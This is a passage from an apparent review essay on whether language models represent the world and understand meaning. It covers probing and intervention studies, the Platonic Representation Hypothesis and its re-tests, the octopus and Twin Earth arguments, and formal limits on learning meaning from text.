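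The closest evidence Williams found is a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models added roughly the same vector (a list of numbers) to the activation for a country, whichever country it was. For example, if activations had only two numbers, "France" might be (1, 0) and "Paris" (1, 2), a difference of (0, 2). Adding that difference to "Poland" at (3, 0) would give (3, 2), the activation for "Warsaw". When the researchers took the vector from the question about Poland and added it to the activation for China, the model tended towards "Beijing".

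This suggests that some models use the relation between countries and capitals, but the evidence is incomplete. The added vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often only moved the right city up the list of likely answers. Williams also considers it speculative that a model works out the difference between France and Paris from the prompt and then applies it to Poland.

Testing whether success depends on the correspondence is harder, because researchers have to compare rival structures. For example, text probably mentions Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the statistics of language differ from the facts about capitals. Williams proposes that researchers adjust a model's activations to match the facts more closely, then separately adjust them to match the statistics, and compare the effects on performance. If the model exploits a correspondence with the facts,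 the first adjustment should improve performance more than the second in at least one layer.

No study that Williams discusses makes this comparison, but Chen and colleagues ran part of the test in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. They then pushed the activation for a city towards or away from its correct coordinates and asked the models which country the city was in. Pushing it away made the answers much worse, while pushing it closer improved them only slightly.

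The researchers suggest that the models were already close to their best. The difference could also arise if large pushes disrupt processing, which would harm the answers whether or not the model uses coordinates. The researchers did not test an alternative structure based on which place names occur together.

### What counts as success

The test requires a standard of success, and Williams argues that Chen and colleagues used the wrong one. They counted an answer as correct if it was true, but their models were trained only to predict text.

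Following Shea, Williams identifies a system's task from the outcomes that caused it to keep behaving as it does. Frogs snap at small black moving things because those things were usually flies, which fed the frogs' ancestors, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. For a model that has only learned to predict text, the relevant outcome is a probable next token. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people had not yet heard, such a model would still succeed by answering "Warsaw".

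Williams argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the task because raters prefer answers partly for being true. An assistant trained this way would fail if it answered "Warsaw" after the move. One could object that raters reward what they believe, so training would reinforce a mistake if most of them thought, for example, that Sydney was the capital of Australia. If raters are usually right or check the answers, truth still helps to explain most of the ratings, but the standard of success is less clear where raters are often wrong.

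A model that only predicts text might still represent the world to help it do so. For instance, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams therefore treats it as an open empirical question whether such models represent anything beyond text. The question is now narrower because many current models also process images or act through software, so their success depends more directly on things other than text.

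In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a similar account for language models, in which an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation could misrepresent the property. Probes can test the first condition. To test the second, Harding suggests intervening to disrupt the information and checking whether the model performs worse.

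Harding lets researchers choose the task, whereas Williams derives it from the model's training. By Harding's standard, Chen and colleagues could reasonably choose geography as the task and score the answers for truth. Harding's approach is more convenient, but it makes the conclusion depend on the researchers' interests. If Chen and colleagues had chosen next-token prediction, the same activations might have failed the test.

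### Functions and mistakes

The possibility of error matters because of a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a person sees a dog, but also occurs when the person sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the horse for one. But if a state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent "dog, or horse in poor light", and it could never be wrong.

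The same problem arises for language models. Harvestmen look like spiders but are not spiders. If a model's "spider" pattern is also active on a description of a harvestman, the model may have misclassified the harvestman as a spider, or the pattern may represent both spiders and harvestmen. A more accurate probe would only give a better list of the texts on which the pattern is active, so it would not settle which explanation is right.

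On function-based accounts, the answer depends on what the state is for. In the classic versions, evolution gives the state its function. Landau and Keren favour Shea's broader version, in which learning and design can also do so. They add that what a state represents depends on how later parts of the system use it, which interpretability research can study. If later layers used the pattern only to retrieve facts that are true of spiders and false of harvestmen, we would have a good reason to call its activity on harvestmen a mistake.

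Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate would behave like the original, but on the classic accounts its brain states would represent nothing, because they have no history. Shea agrees that they would represent nothing in the first moments, but holds that they would gain content as the duplicate learned from its surroundings.

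On such views, two language models with identical weights could represent different things if their developers had trained them differently. Both models would have the same activations and respond identically to every intervention, so no structural experiment could tell them apart. To determine what a model represents, researchers would need to know how it was trained, even if they knew everything about its internals. This is a limit in principle, but it is usually mild in practice for developers, who know how they trained their own models.

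Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident that language models represent the world. They argue that language models satisfy the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and functional theories of representation. For functional theories, they treat training as a kind of selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing errors. They accept that structure alone may leave open what a state refers to, but think other conditions can help settle it.

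Their survey makes a good case that text-trained models could meet these conditions. However, the evidence for different conditions often comes from different models. The evidence for information and causal effects comes partly from a network trained on Othello, while the evidence for structure comes from the colour and direction experiments, neither of which intervened on activations. To show that a particular pattern is a representation, researchers would need to show that the same pattern meets all the conditions.

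### Whether different models are converging

If many separately trained models arrived at the same internal structure, one might think it reflects the world rather than the quirks of one model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that models are converging in this way, even when some are trained on images and others on text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. According to the hypothesis, images and text are like those shadows, and better models recover more of the world that produces both.

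The researchers compared language and vision models on images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, one finds the $k$ other images that the vision model treats as most similar, then the $k$ other captions that the language model treats as most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

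Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, which means that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the agreement is very unlikely to be accidental, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

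They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that do not. Under idealised conditions, the similarity such a model assigns to $a$ and $b$ becomes, up to a constant,

$$K(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If two colours each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, they appear together four times as often as they would by chance, and $K$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If every event in the world had exactly one image and one description, these probabilities would be the same for images and text, so models of either would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues illustrated this by deriving a layout of colours from how often they appear together in photographs. It roughly matched the layouts derived from language models and from human perception.

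Real images and descriptions do not match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph can show what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and found that more detailed captions agreed better with the images.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations could not converge to the supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, because it is not a representation. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but Huh and colleagues could say instead that models converge on the similarities given by $K$.

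### What the re-tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can seem more alike than smaller ones when they aren't. Some similarity measures rise by chance when activations have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the highest similarity score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, so an accidentally high score is more likely than with two models with fewer layers.

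To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the best score each time. If $s$ is the original score and $c$ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right).$$

If $c$ were 0.4, a score of 0.5 would shrink to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction greatly changed the results for measures that compare all the similarities at once. For one common measure of this kind, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the overlap of neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are near one another but not on the whole geometry. They see this as refining the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

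*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this distinction is drawn in the wrong place, because the earlier comparison changed both the scale of the structure being measured and whether distances counted. The measure for neighbours used only which items were related, while the measures for the whole geometry also depended on distances. The paper therefore adds a measure of overall structure that compares only which items are linked. For each model, it connects all the items into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts how many links two models' trees share. Larger models agreed more on this measure too, and its scores rose and fell almost exactly with those for neighbours.

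Agreement was much weaker when the researchers also required the distances to match. When a shared link lost about 60% of its credit for a 10% difference in distance, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Under a standard ten times stricter, both fell below 6%. Some decline was inevitable, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded. This is a problem for the mathematical argument because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, models that assigned the same similarities would also agree on distances.

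Agreement on neighbours also depends on how many items researchers compare. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 items to millions. When the number of neighbours stayed small, agreement between image and text models dropped, while agreement between models of the same kind of data remained stable. Agreement between image and text models was also stable when each item's neighbours were the closest 1% of the set. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a dog may be any other dog, but in a huge set it may be a dog of the same breed in the same pose, which a caption might not mention. So the models seem to share broad categories more than fine distinctions. The study also found that the trend towards greater agreement levelled off for the strongest language models.

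### A shared world or shared data

Independently trained models still agree on many relations after the re-tests, and chance does not explain the agreement. But it could come from their data, because people tend to photograph and write about the same things. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, agreed most with language models. Its agreement fell when developers trained it further to classify images. Huh and colleagues also mention that AI researchers share preferences and hardware, which may lead them to build similar models.

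Landau and Keren add that even perfect agreement between models would not establish what they represent. Two models could organise their activations in the same way and make the same mistake about harvestmen, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. A similarity score also does not show that either model uses the shared structure. They suggest studying what the activations do for a model on particular tasks instead of comparing them in the abstract.

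Cases where the data and the facts differ would provide a better test. If people write about and photograph Sydney more than Canberra, a language model and a vision model might both link Australia most strongly with Sydney, but that link would not amount to representing which city is the capital. Convergence would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation of the world if models agreed with one another and with the facts where the biases in their training data pointed in different directions.

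## What internal evidence can show about meaning

Researchers with a complete account of a model's internals could still disagree about whether the model understands the word "coconut". Such an account would cover what each pattern of activations responds to, how later layers use it, and which structures in the world it matches. An internalist would search the account for the right concepts, while a referentialist would search it for whatever enables the model to determine when sentences about coconuts are true. A pragmatist would only want to know how the model will use the word.

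### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, the observable side of language such as text, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English but is excellent at noticing which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one islander in place of the other, with messages much like those the other would have sent. But the octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so its statistics about the word would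 not help it pick one out from a pile of objects. Statistics linking "coconut" to other words would not help either, because the octopus doesn't know what those words stand for.

The octopus would almost certainly fail to find the coconut, but it is much less clear that its words therefore mean nothing to it, and researchers disagree about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

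### Internalism and relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. They also understand "postage stamp", although a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so people cannot understand the word by knowing a list of them. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, the word gets most of its meaning from its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

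Text contains clues to these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention AlphaFold, a network trained to predict the shapes of single proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, even though its training included no zinc ions. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like, but they treat reference as one optional part of a concept.

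Some internalists argue that neither a model's architecture nor its training data can settle which meanings it has, because these don't reveal how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, internal evidence is indispensable. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment. Researchers could test whether a model's concepts are related in this way by altering its concept of payment and checking whether its conclusions about stamps change accordingly. If many such tests succeeded, these internalists would have direct evidence of understanding, though several explanations may fit the same results.

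Other internalists require more. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy describe words as instructions to the brain systems that people use for thought, planning and reasoning, and they argue that current language models lack the systems needed to give most expressions their meaning. An experiment could help settle whether a model has a planning system that its words feed into, but not whether understanding requires one. So even on internalism, the view most favourable to structural methods, researchers first have to agree on which structures understanding requires.

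### Referentialism and Twin Earth

The best possible experiment for a referentialist could show that the model turns any description into a record of which things are where, and that editing this record changes which sentences the model accepts. Li, Nye and Andreas found a limited version of this with beakers and locked-up keys. A complete version would let researchers map sentences to situations, but it might not settle whether the record is about chests and keys or about something else that stands in the same relations.

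Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why with a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O but XYZ, a different chemical that seems exactly the same. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam argued that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. When chemists on Earth discovered that water was H₂O, they learned something about water and did not give the word a new meaning. Externalism is the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as which liquid is in the rivers.

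Suppose that engineers on each planet train a language model on texts written before the discovery. The two collections could be identical letter for letter, and so could the models' weights. If externalism is true and the models' words refer at all, "water" refers to different things in the two models' outputs. As with identical models that have different training histories, no structural experiment could reveal the difference. Here the training data would not reveal it either, so researchers would have to know which planet the texts came from.

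If externalism is right, what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the system using it, so internal structure alone cannot settle the word's reference. The same limit applies to experiments on human brains, so it is not a special weakness of methods for studying models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Ellie Pavlick's position that researchers should decide whether models have grounded meanings by studying their representations. On an externalist view, researchers would also need to study how the model is connected to the world.

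### Inheriting reference from a community

Externalism also suggests how the octopus's words could refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a single sentence about him: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Nothing Luke believes picks out Peano, but his word still refers to him because Luke got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would not refer to anyone, because it would have no such history.

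Language models also get their words from this community. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that the forms in a model's input have a history that connects them to things, whether or not the model has access to that history. They compare the model to someone who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates with the world only through text on a screen. If this person came to write fluent messages, most people would accept that the person could refer to Peano. Koch also argues that models can use names with their usual reference, using a causal theory inspired by the philosopher Saul Kripke.

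Luke's case shows that internal evidence can even suggest the wrong referent. His beliefs about "Peano" fit Gödel, so someone who could read them all might conclude that he uses the name to refer to Gödel. A researcher who compared a model's activations for a name with descriptions of various people could make the same mistake.

However, referentialists about understanding require more than a word that refers. Putnam noted that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. Their word "elm" still refers to elms, partly because they leave the distinction to experts, but they are in a poor position to know whether "This is an elm" is true. A model's words might likewise refer without the model understanding them. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer and set aside whether the model refers to anything. Referentialists still need internal evidence to find out what the model can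 distinguish.

### The objection from intentions

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not determine what it refers to. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why the word doesn't refer to XYZ. But wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Letting chemists decide what the word refers to doesn't obviously help, because even they mean different things by "water" in different experiments.

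In Kripke's account, what a name refers to depends on its history and also on each new speaker intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the related point that someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature. Externalism may therefore allow a model to refer to Peano without knowing about him, but still require it to have intentions. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would prevent models from referring if they had such intentions, or if reference did not require them, but has doubts about both.

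Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. They point out that a small child can refer to things without being able to think about reference or speech communities, so the intention can be at most implicit. They leave open whether models have it.

This seems to be the central question, and internal evidence can bear on it. If Luke learned that Gödel proved the theorem, he would conclude that he had been wrong about Peano, not that he had been talking about Gödel all along. Researchers could look for a state in a model that tracks whom other people use a name for, separately from what the model believes about that person, and test whether this state controls how the model responds to corrections. Such a state would serve much of the function of an intention to use the name as others do, though it would not convince philosophers who think that intending requires consciousness or goals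 of one's own.

Baggio and Murphy add that the argument from history works better for names and words for natural kinds than for the rest of the language. It is unclear what the history of the word "democracy" leads back to, or where "here" is when a language model writes it. They also hold that people, rather than words, refer. But they see a problem with denying reference altogether, since a model's biography of Peano could then be true or false only through its readers' interpretations.

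### How much meaning assertions can reveal

These arguments concern what a model's words refer to. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) instead studied how much a perfect learner could work out about meaning from text in artificial languages similar to computer code. Programmers often write tests, such as `assert x == 3`, which assert that two expressions have the same value. These tests give a learner indirect evidence about what the code means.

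The researchers represent this evidence by an oracle, an imaginary device that truthfully answers any question of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" A program $\mu$ may ask it finitely many questions and must then write down a representation of an expression. A second program $\delta$, which has no access to the oracle, receives two representations and a context. The pair succeeds if, for all valid expressions $e$ and $e'$ and every context $\kappa$,

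$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta\big(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa\big) = 1,$$

where $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ is the value of $e$ in $\kappa$.

The first theorem shows that some pair of programs succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The program $\mu$ goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and represents the expression by the position of the first match. For "2+2" and "1+3", the first match is "4", so both get the same representation.

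The second theorem is a negative result about languages in which an expression's value can depend on its context. Each language in the proof has a secret number $m$, which may be infinite. A function returns "true" if a number $n$, given by the context, is less than $m$. If $m$ is infinite, the function always returns "true", and $\mu$ gets the answer "same as true" for every $n$ it queries. It has to stop at some point, say after querying values up to 1,000. If $m$ had been 1,001, $\mu$ would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. But when $n$ is 1,001, the function is true in the first language and false in the second, so $\delta$ must be wrong about one of them.

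The proof is correct but depends on strict requirements. The system must be right in every context, however large the number, and $\mu$ must finish before the relevant context is specified. If $\mu$ could query $n = 1{,}001$ directly, one query would be enough. If $n$ could not exceed a million, about 20 queries would be enough, because each one can halve the remaining range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder than code. People also miss some consequences of what they read, and we do not usually conclude that they don't understand it.

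The positive theorem is also limited, because a system can match every equality in a language without connecting the language to the world. For example, giving "2+2" and "4" the same representation captures that they are equal, but not that either is the number of legs on a dog.

### What a single utterance leaves out

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) ask how well anyone could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. In their model, a speaker with an intended meaning $M$ produces an utterance $U$ in a context $C$ that the listener shares. The context includes everything other than the current utterance. Communication is one-way and lasts a single turn.

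They measure uncertainty by entropy $H$, in bits. Two equally likely meanings amount to one bit of uncertainty, and four amount to two. The uncertainty that remains after someone has read the utterance has two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The first part would remain even if the reader knew the context. The second is what the context would clear up. If there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ of recovering the right one satisfies

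$$p \leq 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)},$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Suppose a sentence leaves four meanings equally likely. Then $H(M \mid U)$ is 2, and the highest $p$ that satisfies the inequality is 0.25, the same as guessing.

The proof uses two facts. A model computes its activations from the utterance, so they cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. Fano's inequality, a standard result, shows that any remaining uncertainty about the meaning implies a minimum error rate. The bound therefore holds for any model and any probe, no matter how much text the model was trained on.

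A second theorem extends this to continuous meanings such as colours, where a guess counts if it is close enough. The proof picks reference points at least twice the permitted error apart and wrongly assumes that a close enough guess always has the same nearest reference point as the true meaning. With reference points at 0 and 2 and a permitted error of 1, for example, a guess of 1.1 is close enough to a true value of 0.9, but their nearest reference points differ. The argument works if speakers only ever mean the reference points, but the general version needs repair. The first theorem does not have this problem.

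The researchers tested six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which were also trained on images. One task used subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that is clear from the situation, so "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The researchers used small networks to predict the intended pronoun, out of 12, from the models' activations. About 80% of the sentences included the pronoun. Someone who read it when it was present and guessed "I" when it was missing would be right 85% of the time. The researchers calculated an accuracy ceiling of about 94%. The networks did not exceed that ceiling or do considerably better than the simple strategy for any of the models.

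In the other task, a speaker described one of three colour chips so that a listener could pick it out. Predictions of the exact colour from messages such as "darkish red" also stayed below the calculated ceiling, which was 70% for the main setting.

These results fit the theory but are not a strong test of it. The researchers seem to have calculated the 94% ceiling for the pronouns using only which pronoun, if any, a sentence contains. The models received the whole sentence, which may contain other clues, so a model could have exceeded that ceiling without contradicting the theorem.

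The title also overstates the theorem, because the limit applies to an utterance without its context. Earlier lines of a conversation count as context, and a language model normally receives them as input. If someone has just written "I'd like some gum", the next line is much less ambiguous. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that context can supply missing information, and that they tested whether meanings could be decoded, not whether the models used them.

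For structural experiments, the theorem is mainly useful as a warning about negative results. A probe may fail to find a speaker's intended meaning because the input never contained it, and in that case a better probe or a better model would fail too.

### What images and interaction change

If the cable also carried labelled photographs, the octopus could learn to pick out coconuts, which would help with its most obvious problem. But photographs would not settle the Twin Earth case, because H₂O and XYZ look alike in them. They also would not change the secret-number argument if they only provided finitely many more examples. Merrill and colleagues leave open what a learner could do by combining several kinds of evidence.

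The image-trained models had no noticeable advantage in the pronoun test, but they received only the subtitles, not the scenes. Their training on images could not provide details of a particular scene, such as who was sitting at the table. The test is therefore little evidence of how well such a model would do if it could watch the programme.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if training preserved the state because this information helped the system succeed. Text can carry the information indirectly, since people who live in the world wrote it, and later training for factual accuracy can make success depend on the facts. Conversely, a model that takes in pixels might learn only patterns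 among pixels. Williams challenges the indirect route by pointing out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

Interaction makes a clearer difference when it is part of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast a language model that merely passes commands to a robot with recent robot models that learn from images, movements and the results of their actions together. In these robot models, some internal states survive training because they help the robot bring about a particular change in the world. If a robot is trained to fetch coconuts, and bringing a ball counts as a failure, there is a good case that the state guiding its choice is about coconuts.

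In Cheng and Cotterell's model, communication ends after one turn. Interaction also removes this assumption, since a listener who is unsure which pronoun the speaker meant can ask.

### Pragmatism and predictions about use

A pragmatist thinks these facts about reference matter only if they affect how the system uses language. Suppose two models use "coconut" equally well in every situation, one through a rich concept and the other through a strange patchwork of mechanisms. A pragmatist would have no reason to say that only the first understands the word. On this view, no discovery about a model's internals could show by itself whether the model understands.

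Internal evidence can still help researchers predict use in cases they have not tested. For example, researchers used the circuit in the sparse network that tracked nested lists to predict an error on very long lists, which they then observed. If the patchwork model's mechanism depended on the word "palm" appearing nearby, researchers could predict that the model would make a mistake in a conversation about a supermarket. The pragmatist would count the mistake as the failure of understanding, and the mechanism as a reason to expect it.

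How much the octopus understands then depends on which uses count. Nobody can ask it by telegraph to pass them a coconut. If it could keep up any conversation the islanders might have, a pragmatist could say that it understood their language well enough for the telegraph, though not for life on the island. Developers face a similar question when they let a model that has only exchanged text control a robot. Experiments on the model's internals may help them predict which abilities will carry over, but they will have to confirm those predictions by watching what it does.
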